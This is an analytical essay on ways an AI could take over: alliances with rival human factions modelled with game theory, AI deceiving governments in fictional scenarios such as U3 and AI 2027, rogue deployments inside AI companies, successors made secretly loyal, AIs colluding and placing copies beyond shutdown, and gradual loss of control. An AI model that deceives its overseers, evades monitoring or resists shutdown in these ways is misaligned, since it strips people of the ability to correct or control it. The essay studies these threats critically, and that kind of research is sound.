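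It isn't obvious whether a takeover by humans or by AI would be worse. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025) tentatively argues that future AI systems will probably live up to human moral standards better than a randomly selected human would. Developers can choose what to reward in training, whereas evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty. But the note also acknowledges that a takeover would be evidence that the AI responsible had bad values. The same applies to humans, since people who stage coups are not a random sample of humanity.

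### Cortés and his allies

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Kokotajlo makes a historical case for this pathway. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, more than 200,000 of them in its capital, Tenochtitlan. Cortés fought some of the peoples he met and allied with others who resented Aztec rule. Two years later he attacked the capital with about 1,000 Spaniards and somewhere between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, so Spaniards made up roughly 1% of his army. After the victory, the Spanish broke their treaties with these allies and took control of the whole region.

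Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He took the emperor hostage and gave orders through him. After killing the emperor, Pizarro allied with some of the Inca generals and then ruled through a puppet. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand European soldiers, captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513. Some of his opponents had more cannons than he did, and he too depended on local allies.

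In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo explained that he was arguing against a simplistic model of military takeover in which a conqueror has to start out stronger than everyone else combined. The conquistadors were much weaker than that. Kokotajlo thinks they had a moderate lead in technology and another in strategy and diplomacy. The second lead came from experience, since the Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands and the Portuguese had spent a century seizing ports around Africa. He therefore suggests imagining humans fighting humans who have AI advisers. In this scenario, the side with the advisers wins, and by the end the advisers are the real rulers and use obedient humans to put down the others.

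Matthew Barnett objected in a comment on the essay that disease was the main reason the conquests succeeded. Smallpox killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac and his successor before Pizarro arrived, and Pizarro exploited the resulting civil war over the succession. In Tenochtitlan, smallpox wrecked the army's chain of command before the final assault. Barnett added that Europeans couldn't conquer African societies, whose people had immunity to these diseases, until the late 19th century.

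Kokotajlo at first responded by limiting his claim to times of "chaos & disruption", but he withdrew the limit after reading three long histories. Some evidence supports withdrawing it, since smallpox also killed Cortés's allies and plague played no part in Afonso's campaigns. But it is unclear how 168 men would have fared against a healthy, united Inca empire, so the limit was probably worth keeping. It weakens his argument only slightly, because the arrival of very capable AI could easily be a time of chaos and disruption.

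The support these conquerors got from home is a more serious problem for the analogy. Cortés's Spanish force doubled despite heavy losses, partly because he defeated and absorbed a larger expedition that a Spanish governor had sent to arrest him. Inca rebels wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements and still lost. Afonso had more support from home than Cortés or Pizarro. Kokotajlo is right that these forces were tiny compared with Spain and Portugal as a whole. But each had a home country that its enemies couldn't reach, whereas a rogue AI's chips would be in buildings that people can bomb or disconnect.

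The sample also leaves out failures. Kokotajlo says that the conquistadors had few failed attempts. But Pánfilo de Narváez, who led the expedition against Cortés, later took about 300 men into the interior of Florida, and only four survived. The three conquests show that a small force can win this way, but not how often.

In *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), the archaeologist David Carballo calls it a myth that 500 Spaniards toppled the Aztec empire. Tens of thousands of Mesoamericans did much of the work, for their own reasons. The city-state of Tlaxcala, which had resisted the Aztecs for decades, fought the Spaniards before joining them, then supplied warriors, local knowledge and a safe refuge. *Behind-the-Scenes of the Spanish Conquest* describes Indigenous participation as a way to survive and perhaps to end continual warfare. Tlaxcala also benefited from the alliance,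 and it campaigned for partial self-government as an "Indian Republic" for the rest of the century.

If local people did most of the fighting, the conquest is poor evidence that a tiny force can overpower an empire. It is better evidence that an outsider can take power through alliances, because the Spanish contributed about 1% of the troops to somebody else's war and ended up ruling both sides. Carballo also explains how the allies could have misjudged the result. A victorious Mesoamerican city-state normally taxed the losers and left their politics and religion alone, so the Tlaxcalans had no reason to expect the direct rule that Spain imposed. A government that thinks of an AI as a kind of weapons supplier might similarly misjudge what the AI would do after a victory.

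### A coup without soldiers

A modern army is harder to split than the Aztec empire was. Mature democracies rarely suffer military coups, according to Davidson and colleagues, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. But a coup can succeed with very few soldiers if the rest of the army stays out of it. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and only ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. AI could allow a few people to seize power without winning over even ten soldiers.

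Even a dictator today depends on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. That check on power disappears if robots and AI systems replace them and obey one person. Davidson and colleagues imagine an army that rushes to buy robots during a war scare. The makers have trained the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody has settled which comes first when the two conflict. Strikes and civil disobedience would also lose much of their force, because AI could do the strikers' work.

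Plotters could also use AI systems that are secretly loyal to them. Suppose that AI systems do most of the research at an AI company, and its chief executive orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation makes its successors loyal to him too, and eventually the army buys robots that pass every safety test but will serve him on command. Inspectors might miss this because the company has better AI than they do. In 2025 this would have been hard to do, because the deception that researchers could train into models was basic and easy to discover.

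Exclusive access to the best AI would make all this easier. Developers use their models internally for months before releasing them to the public, and those months would matter much more if AI sped up research. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that the first four months of fully automated AI research would bring as much progress as three years at recent rates. A few executives or officials might then have AI far better at hacking, strategy and weapons design than anyone else's, possibly without outsiders knowing.

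Davidson and colleagues are mainly concerned with people who want power. An AI with its own aims could use some of the same developments:

| Development | What a human plotter gains | What a misaligned AI gains |
|---|---|---|
| Machines replace soldiers and officials | Nobody is left to refuse an illegal order | The same, if it controls the machines |
| The machines obey one leader | The leader can order a coup | Nothing if they truly obey, a great deal if they only pretend to |
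| AI systems have hidden loyalties | Control of systems that others trust | The same, if the loyalty is to the AI |
| Only a few people have the best AI | Nobody can match or inspect it | Fewer people who might notice what it is doing |

The human power grab that most resembles an AI takeover is one that relies on AIs with a hidden loyalty to the plotter. Davidson and colleagues compare hidden loyalty with scheming, in which training produces strategic deception that nobody intended. A plotter would produce the same kind of deception on purpose. An AI that designed its own successors could make them loyal to itself, and any gap in inspections that let an executive hide such a plot would let the AI hide one too. An AI that really obeyed a leader would make a human takeover easier but an AI takeover harder.

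Another of their scenarios would require very little of an AI. Most of an army's officers consult the same AI adviser. Plotters hack it and have it tell all the officers at once that a coup already has broad support, so nobody resists. A misaligned adviser could tell the same lie without being hacked, but it would still need officers who believed it without checking with one another, and human plotters ready to occupy the government buildings.

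### Playing two powers against each other

The United States and China are the obvious rivals for an AI to exploit. In 2024, a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project for general AI, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Donald Trump as saying, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A government that believes this has a strong reason to accept an AI's help and ignore warnings about it.

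The most detailed story of this kind is *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years*, by the AI safety researcher Clymer. In it, a model called U3 secretly gains control of its developer's data centres. U3 then lets an Israeli informant steal a compressed copy, and within months it is running in Israel, China and Russia, each of which thinks it has acquired a useful tool.

U3 next plants a false memo that convinces the CIA that China will invade Taiwan in three months. It also feeds China false reports that the United States is about to attack its AI supply chain. Finally, it imitates a military commander's voice, supplies the right authentication codes and orders an American ship to fire on a Chinese base. In the war that follows, the two countries use up most of their conventional long-range missiles within two weeks. Clymer compares U3's tactic to how the conquistadors turned local peoples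 against one another. U3 then releases engineered diseases, having already vaccinated the criminal gangs and cult leaders it has chosen as helpers.

Clymer calls the story his worst nightmare and says it isn't a prediction. It is also a poor test of whether a weak AI could win through alliances, because U3 does research about a thousand times as fast as human experts before the war begins. Foreign spies' early theft of the model requires much less ability from the AI, since intelligence services would want to steal such a model anyway. The forgeries are more doubtful because they work only if neither government checks with the other. Even in the story, suspicious officials keep the war from turning nuclear, and the two countries quickly sign an emergency treaty once the diseases spread.

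The story is more convincing about why people ignore warnings. Rival AI systems report that U3 is misaligned, but officials dismiss them because companies that have fallen behind have a strong motive to call the leader reckless. A real government would face the same difficulty if a rival asked it to shut down a valuable data centre, claiming that a rogue AI was running there. The government would have to judge whether the claim was true or a trick to win the race.

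*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that a country could be confident of winning a war because it didn't know an enemy had already compromised its systems in a secret cyberattack. A third party could also use AI to deceive both sides in a crisis, when leaders have little time to check. But the paper finds that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. The rivalry that an AI would exploit depends partly on policy, so governments could reduce it.

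### Why both sides might accept

A simple game shows why two factions, A and B, might both accept an AI's help even though they would be better off if neither did. Each chooses to accept or refuse. The first number in each cell is A's result and the second is B's. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | B refuses | B accepts |
|---|---|---|
| A refuses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A accepts | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

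If both refuse, their rivalry continues and each gets 3. If only one accepts, it defeats the other and gets 4, while the other gets 0. If both accept, neither gains an edge and the AI has a foothold on both sides, so each gets only 1.

Suppose an AI offers an alliance to each of two rival factions, A and B. If B refuses, A gets a payoff of 4 by accepting and 3 by refusing. If B accepts, A gets 1 by accepting and 0 by refusing. A does better by accepting in either case, and so does B, so both accept and get 1 each, when they would have got 3 each by refusing. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The AI only has to persuade each side that the other might accept, not that the AI is trustworthy.

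Inspections could change the outcome. Suppose inspectors have a probability p of catching a faction before the AI's help has made any difference, and that if they do, the other faction accepts help too. A faction that secretly accepts can then expect 4 − 3p, which is less than 3 if p is more than one third. Even that detection rate may be hard to reach, because it is much harder for inspectors to tell what a data centre is computing than to count missiles.

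Repeated dealings can have a similar effect. Say that the factions play the game every year, and that after one of them accepts, both accept for ever. Accepting first then gains a faction 1 point this year and costs it 2 points in every later year. If a faction values next year's points at a fraction δ of this year's, it does better to keep refusing when:

2δ ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ 1, which means δ ≥ 1/3

Most governments care about next year at least a third as much as this one, but a large enough advantage might end the game. Let w be the chance that a faction which accepts first wins permanently and gets 4 points every year from then on. Refusing is then worthwhile only if δ(1 − w) ≥ 1/3, where δ is the weight a faction gives next year relative to this one. If δ is 0.9, refusing stops being worthwhile once w exceeds about 63%. An AI seeking a faction's help therefore has a strong reason to promise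 it a decisive strategic advantage, whether or not the AI can deliver one.

The payoffs also assume that a faction which accepts alone keeps what it wins. If it expects the AI to betray it with probability b and leave it with nothing, accepting alone is worth 4(1 − b). When b is more than a quarter, this is less than the 3 it gets if both refuse. The faction would then refuse if it trusted the other to refuse, but would still accept if it thought the other was accepting. So convincing both governments that the AI is dangerous could do as much good as inspections, if each also knows the other is convinced.

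### How the alliance could break down

An AI's human allies might abandon it, as several city-states that joined Cortés later abandoned him. A faction that accepts an AI's help because it fears a human enemy has a reason to make peace with that enemy once it fears the AI more. Other AI systems might also side with that enemy, so the AI's help may not give its faction much of a lead.

Conspiracies also leak. Suppose that 20 people know their government is sheltering a rogue AI, and each has a 2% chance of revealing it in any month. The chance that the secret lasts a year is 0.98²⁴⁰, or less than 1%. If only five people know and each has a 0.5% chance, the secret's chance of lasting a year rises to 0.995⁶⁰, or about 74%. These figures are invented, but they show why an AI would want few knowing allies, which limits what those allies can do for it. A leak also threatens the AI only if people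 believe it. In Clymer's story, a whistleblower makes the headlines, but many readers take the claim for a conspiracy theory. And if the people helping an AI think they are just using it, they have no secret to reveal.

The faction can also turn the AI off, study it or retrain it, none of which the Tlaxcalans could do to Cortés. This is probably the best reason to doubt the pathway, at least early in the alliance. The faction's control weakens as it comes to rely on the AI, since switching the AI off mid-war might mean losing. After a victory, however, the faction needs the AI much less and can get rid of it more safely. An AI that foresaw this would have to secure its position before the war ended, perhaps by placing copies where its allies couldn't reach them.

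Neither side can easily make a credible promise. The faction can't prove that it will keep the AI running after the war, and the AI can't prove that it will give up power. An alliance can still work as long as both sides keep gaining from it, as wartime alliances between hostile states have shown. But it is likely to be tense, with each side preparing for it to end.

### Would a ruling AI spare its subjects?

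Even if the AI came to dominate, it might have reasons to treat people tolerably. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) assumes an AI that does not care about human welfare and wants resources that people own. If governments can punish theft, it trades. If it is too strong to punish but people can move to the territory of a rival AI, it takes only part of what they produce, because taking everything would drive them away.

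When people have nowhere to go, the AI's own future income can still restrain it. If it seizes everything today, people have little reason to produce more tomorrow. Let S be what it gets by seizing everything this year, s its yearly income after that, T the yearly income from a bearable tax, and δ the value it places on next year's income relative to this year's. It prefers to tax if:

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

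Suppose that seizing everything brings in 10 this year and 2 in every later year, while a tax brings in 5 every year. The AI chooses the tax if its discount factor δ is at least 0.625. Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan, and he warns that developers who deliberately make AI short-sighted might make it more predatory. People have some leverage even over an AI that has only one chance to take from them. Because it can't steal what they haven't produced yet, they can produce just enough to live on until it pays them in advance.

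On this account, the worst outcome happens only if people can't punish the AI, they can't escape it, and it is impatient. Even if the worst outcome were avoided, the AI would still have taken over. Thompson calls the ruler a "rational autocrat", and his argument is consistent with the ruler keeping well-fed slaves.

The argument depends on the AI wanting what people produce. In the example, income falls to 2 after the seizure because people stop working. If the AI could put robots on the same land and earn 6 a year, seizing everything would bring in 10 at first and then 6 every year, while the tax would bring in only 5 a year. Seizure would then be the better choice however patient the AI was. Thompson replies that an AI might leave ordinary work to people because its computing power was worth more elsewhere. That is true only while people cost less than the machines that could replace them.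 Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 after production grows. People need food, water and land, and might be unable to live on less than $1 an hour.

Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from humans. It would have little reason to steal from them, but it might ruin their environment as a side effect, and he suggests that people could pay it to do less damage. It is unclear what they could offer an AI that wanted nothing they had. The AI's patience might not protect them either, because a patient AI would be more willing to bear the cost of replacing them with machines.

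## Taking control from inside an AI company

Many researchers now think that a misaligned AI would do better to stay inside the company that developed it, because escaping would mean giving up most of what it needs. An escaped AI would have to find chips, pay for them, hide from their owners and win over people who have no reason to trust it. The company already buys the chips and electricity, gives its AI agents access to its code and asks them to help build the next generation of models. A misaligned AI could do its job well, use the trust this earned to shape its successors, and gradually gain control of the company and then of a government that depended on the company, perhaps without its weights ever leaving the data centre.

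Executives could use the same position to seize power for themselves, but in this pathway the AI has aims that nobody at the company chose.

### How the work could pass to the agents

AI companies openly want to automate their own research. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) cites OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who expects an AI "research intern" by late 2026 and a fully automated research system by 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60%. Companies that sell AI have reasons to exaggerate its prospects, but they are not the only ones worried about automated research. The paper also cites interviews with 25 leading researchers from industry and universities, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

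Once agents do most of the research, progress could speed up, because better AI would produce better AI researchers. In the simplest model, the AI's research ability C improves in proportion to itself:

dC/dt = k × C

Ability then doubles at regular intervals. But this already describes the present quite well. Lermen uses estimates that the computing power available for AI doubles every 7 months, and that better methods halve the computing needed for a given result every 8 months. Together they give a doubling time τ of:

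1/τ = 1/7 + 1/8, so τ ≈ 3.7 months

The simple equation does not produce an intelligence explosion on its own. Either k has to jump when AI replaces human researchers, or each improvement has to make the next one easier, so that the doubling time keeps shrinking.

People would also no longer be able to check the work. Lermen imagines 10,000 agents that each produce 1,000 tokens a second, or almost a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading 40 hours a week would read about 100 million words a day, roughly a ten-thousandth of the total. If the number of agents grew with the supply of chips, that fraction would fall to about a millionth within four years.

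This overstates the difficulty somewhat, since a manager doesn't need to read every draft to see that a program now runs twice as fast. The difficulty remains for results that are harder to test, such as whether a new model is honest. The company could have other AI systems write summaries, but its staff would have to trust them. Lermen adds that people tend to stop double-checking an automated process after the first few rounds go well.

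By this stage the agents would be writing the training tasks for new models and grading the answers. They could pass on their aims to these successors deliberately, or unintentionally by grading according to their own habits. A government that used the successors for intelligence, defence and advice would then be relying on systems that shared the agents' aims.

### The story told in AI 2027

The best-known version of this pathway is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), which follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. The company focuses on building AI that can do AI research. By March 2027 it is running 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3, which together can do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers at 30 times human speed. In September it has 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each better at AI research than any human, and makes a year's worth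 of progress in methods every week.

Agent-4's training rewarded success at difficult tasks much more reliably than honesty, so the model cares about succeeding and advancing research, and treats OpenBrain's rules the way a ruthless chief executive treats regulations. It doesn't try to leave the data centre, because if it keeps looking trustworthy, it will get to design the next model, Agent-5, which it plans to make loyal to itself.

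OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them, and a whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, because the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. Agent-4 then builds Agent-5 with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4.

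Soon most senior officials in Washington are talking to Agent-5 for hours every day. It could perhaps stage a coup in December 2027, but people might still manage to shut it down, so it prefers to give good advice and become indispensable. The Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, works out what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same. The two have different aims but agree to support each other against the humans. Each persuades its own country's military that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and the military responds by giving it factories and weapons to manage.

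In 2029 the two AIs propose peace. Both countries will replace their systems with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which will supposedly want America and China to flourish. It actually serves a compromise between the two AIs, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone. (In an alternative ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way and OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down.)

In the pact, the AIs ally with each other and deceive the two nations, whereas in the usual alliance scenario an AI allies with a human faction. The pact could also avoid the problem that an AI and a human faction can't make each other credible promises. Two AIs that build a successor together can each inspect it before handing over control, and afterwards neither is left to break the agreement. But this only works if they can identify another AI's real goals, which the humans in the story can't do.

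The number of AI factions also matters. Astral Codex Ten reports Kokotajlo's view that all copies of one company's model would probably share the same deep values and act as a single faction. With three to ten large companies, there would be few enough factions to make a deal. If each copy instead took its aims from its assigned job, there would be many more factions, and humans might find allies among them.

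Kokotajlo and colleagues don't rule out escape either. Agent-4 might leave if it couldn't work out how to control its successor, if it thought getting caught would have only minor consequences for it, or if it wanted to act without waiting for human approval.

### How the forecast has held up

The scenario's title is misleading about what Kokotajlo and colleagues expected. Their median forecasts ranged from 2028 to 2035 when they published it, and their dates have since moved in both directions. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* quoted Kokotajlo as writing that things were going "somewhat slower" than the scenario, and gave 2034 as the revised date for superintelligence. A few months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has an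 automated coder when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo and two colleagues estimated that the world was moving at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. They also tried a simple forecast based on how much AI speeds up programmers. If x is the present speed-up, they assume that x − 1 doubles at regular intervals, and that the automated coder arrives when the speed-up reaches 20:

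months remaining = doubling time × log₂(19 ÷ (x − 1))

Kokotajlo's own estimates, a present speed-up of 2 and a doubling time of 5 months, give a wait of about 21 months, until the spring of 2028. But the present speed-up is uncertain. Anthropic employees surveyed in April 2026 put it at 4 on average, while a METR study found only 1.04 to 1.2. METR considered its result too low because keen users of AI were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 lengthens the wait to 33 months, so even this large a difference in today's speed-up moves the date by only a year, provided the doubling continues.

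The scenario's prediction of "coding automation" in early 2026 was good, but its prediction that China would merge its AI projects in mid-2026 seems to have been wrong. Its picture of one dominant American company is also out of date, and the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a new version in which two competitors are only a month behind the leader.

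The most detailed criticism of the forecasting is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, in which a writer called titotal examines the mathematics. Eli Lifland, who helped to build the model, accepted some of titotal's corrections. He and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes but maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. Longterm Wiki summarises a broader objection from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who found the story as vivid as a thriller but thought a forecast needed probabilities.

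Marcus's objection matters more to the question of takeover, because a mistake about dates would only mean that the story happens later. Nobody has a well-founded estimate of how likely the committee is to vote to carry on, or how likely two AIs with different aims are to reach a deal and keep it. The story shows how such events could fit together, but a reader who doubts one of them can reasonably doubt everything that follows.

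### Could agents already hide inside a company?

Agents would take a first step towards this kind of takeover by setting up a rogue deployment, running on the company's computers without anyone's knowledge or permission. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, objects that the word "rogue" makes software sound human. That may be true in headlines, but this definition doesn't attribute human qualities to the agents.

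METR examined whether AI agents could start rogue deployments inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. The companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. Such a deployment probably wouldn't have survived a serious effort to find and remove it.

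METR disclosed that any company could have withdrawn without the public finding out, and that all of them could remove private details. It also said it had left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that mattered little to the result, partly to preserve its working relationships. The published account is therefore more likely to be too favourable than too harsh. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the following months, and planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

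In August 2026, after helping investigate the July break-in at Hugging Face, Ajeya Cotra predicted that within six months the best agents would probably be able to establish a covert, lasting rogue deployment. Platformer quotes her as writing that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

In her scenario, a covert deployment starts to become a takeover when the agents bring newer and more capable models into the group and try to ensure that those models share its interests. They weaken the company's security so that the group can work more easily. Meanwhile the company, unaware of this, hands over more and more of its operations to the same models, until the group controls both the company and the development of future AI. If governments and armies depend on those systems by then, the group can seize power over them as well.

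Cotra's six months apply only to the ability to set up the covert deployment. One reader of her post thought that most of the ways an AI might defeat humanity, including engineered diseases and a sudden robot coup, wouldn't be available that soon. This is a good reason to doubt a takeover by February 2027, but it doesn't contradict her claim. Another reader asked why OpenAI hadn't tested its models on machines with no network. A company can do that for a test, but not for agents it uses to run its research. A third suggested that the agents in July were just trying very hard to complete a task. This is a better objection, because agents with no goal beyond their current task have little reason to maintain a secret operation for months. Cotra answers that another jump in ambition, cooperation and deceptiveness, as large as the one she saw in July, could give them a reason.

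The six months end in late February 2027, so it is too early to judge the forecast. It may still be hard to judge then, because it concerns what agents could do, and a covert deployment succeeds only if nobody finds it. "More than 50% of the way" is even harder to assess, because there is no agreed way to measure the distance to a takeover and most of the steps in Cotra's chain have not happened yet.

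### How much research can AI do?

AI agents can already outdo experienced researchers on some well-defined problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, such as deception and flattery, without making the models much less capable. The agents proposed training methods and data, tried them and kept what worked. Their best methods beat ideas from experienced researchers. The methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't optimised for and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't improve the results.

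Each of these failures had a score, so an agent could try many methods and see which scored best. Choosing which research is worth doing provides no such feedback, so it is harder to train a model to do it well.

METR's November tests included work that calls for this kind of judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's earlier collection. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but when models designed new tests for AI systems, METR's staff judged none of them useful. The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. By contrast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* mentions preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human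 experts at judging research directions, though only on tasks with checkable answers.

AI has sped up research despite its poor judgement, because people can supply the judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used private information to estimate how much faster Anthropic was progressing. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that abilities were improving at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

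Anthropic's safety policy treats a twofold speedup of its research by AI as a warning threshold. In a document published in August, the company said the speedup had not yet reached that level. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version of that document. Given a range of 1.3 to 3, the difference between 1.97 and 2 means very little. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

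Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, also thinks Anthropic has crossed it. She calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz adds that a doubling by October 2026 puts Anthropic several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. That scenario doesn't reach a doubling of overall progress until March 2027, but by then its AI has fully automated programming, whereas people at Anthropic were still doing part of the work when the company reached a doubling. Whether the acceleration compounds depends on what work remains for people and machines once AI has taken over the easier parts.

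### Why the slowest part sets the limit

Suppose that AI takes over a fraction f of the work and does it s times as fast, while the rest takes as long as before. The whole then speeds up by:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If AI does 90% of the work instantly, the remaining 10% still takes a tenth of the original time, so the whole runs at most ten times faster.

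| Share of work that AI takes over | Speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | Speed-up if AI is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 75% | 3.1 | 4 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 98% | 8.5 | 50 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

Kokotajlo and colleagues allow for bottlenecks. In their scenario, superhuman AI programmers speed up progress in methods by only 4 times, because experiments need chips and other research skills lag behind. Six months later, Agent-4 raises the speedup to 50 times. By the formula, this requires the share of the work that AI can't speed up to shrink from at most a quarter to at most a fiftieth. Much of the argument about an intelligence explosion is about whether that could happen so quickly.

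Some of the remaining work is hard to speed up. Training Agent-4 takes about three weeks in the story, and at that rate a company could train no more than 17 generations one after another in a year, however clever the AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects abundant AI labour to speed up mathematics and computer science much more than fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. AI research has features of both, since an agent can write code in seconds but may have to wait days to learn whether a new training method works. Lermen also lists limited data, hardware supply and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas as obstacles.

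The formula assumes, however, that researchers keep doing the same work in the same proportions. AI might choose experiments better, run them on smaller models or predict their results without running them. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but this is weak evidence about much higher speeds. Progress can double in speed even if AI can't speed up half of the work, so a company at that stage might not yet have met the bottleneck that would stop it at 5 or 10 times the original speed.

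Even a speedup limited to tenfold would be enough to cause trouble. A year's progress would take about five weeks, and a company three months ahead of its competitors would be two and a half years ahead at the old pace. Human review is also one of the slow parts. If AI does 90% of the work instantly, and the rest is split equally between running experiments and having people check results, a company can go from 10 times to 20 times the original speed by dropping the checks. Companies can choose to check less even when they can't shorten the experiments, and the committee in *AI 2027* faces roughly that choice with a competitor two months behind.

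### Whether successors would inherit the aims

Lermen expects automation to help research on abilities more than research on alignment, because tests can score an AI's programming but not its honesty. Researchers haven't agreed on some basic questions about alignment, such as what an AI should do when the people it answers to give it conflicting instructions. On this view, a company that automated both kinds of research at once would improve its models' abilities faster than it learned to control them.

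A misaligned AI would have the same difficulty passing on its aims, because it would have to solve the alignment problem for itself. This is why Sable, in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, puts off building a smarter successor. Agent-4 gets around the problem by using 300,000 superhuman researchers and giving Agent-5 one simple goal instead of its own complicated aims. Today's agents have neither advantage. They can train a model to do better on a measurable test, as Chen and colleagues found, so they might train one to pass a test of loyalty to themselves, but they would have about as little evidence as their developers do about whether the loyalty was real.

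This is a good reason to doubt that an AI of roughly today's abilities could carry out the plan in *AI 2027*. But it protects people less than it might seem to, because a successor could be dangerous without sharing its maker's aims. If the agents tried to pass on their aims and failed, the company could end up with a more capable model whose aims neither the agents nor the developers intended.

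## Gradual loss of control without an attack

In a gradual loss of control, there may be no plot to discover, unlike when an AI company loses control of its own agents. People hand work and decisions to AI one task at a time because it is better or cheaper, until they can no longer control the results or take the decisions back. Each step can look sensible to the people taking it, and living standards may rise during much of this process.

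This pathway doesn't require stolen weights or a scheming model, but anyone who argues that it is plausible has to explain why people who still own the companies and still vote would let it happen.

### Getting what we can measure

*What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. A campaign can try thousands of messages and keep the ones that win votes for a candidate, but it can't find out by trial and error whether her election would bring about the kind of society a voter wants. Machine learning is trial and error on a vast scale, so it helps far more with easy-to-measure goals. Companies get better at making profits and politicians get better at seeming to solve problems, whether or not anyone benefits.

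For a while people notice the failures and fix them by choosing a better measure or banning a particular trick. As the systems grow more complicated, people need AI to help fix them too, and they have to train that AI on something measurable. In this scenario, which Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", investors own shares in ever more profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world, but eventually their advisers just persuade them that they have had an effect. He doubts there would be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, because people really would be getting richer for a while, and a state that slowed down would fall behind its rivals.

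In the more violent half of the essay, training might produce systems that seek influence, because doing well in training is a good way to get it. These systems would make themselves useful until a war or cyberattack set off so many failures at once that people couldn't recover. This is closer to Bostrom's covert phase than to a gradual handover, but Christiano also includes a quiet version, in which military leaders give an order one day and their automated forces ignore it.

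Recent results fit his starting point fairly well, since AI agents have done better on research problems that have a score than on research that requires judgement. It is less clear that the gap will keep widening, because developers have strong reasons to close it.

### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch imagines several firms selling software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. The software soon does most of the managing, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies, in fields like construction, materials and utilities, trade more and more with one another until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. They replace their human staff, who receive very generous retirement packages.

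The companies sell people cheap goods, so nobody can prove in court that the companies do harm. Even their own boards can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' aims are bad for people, the factories are well defended and people depend on them. The companies then gradually use up things that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

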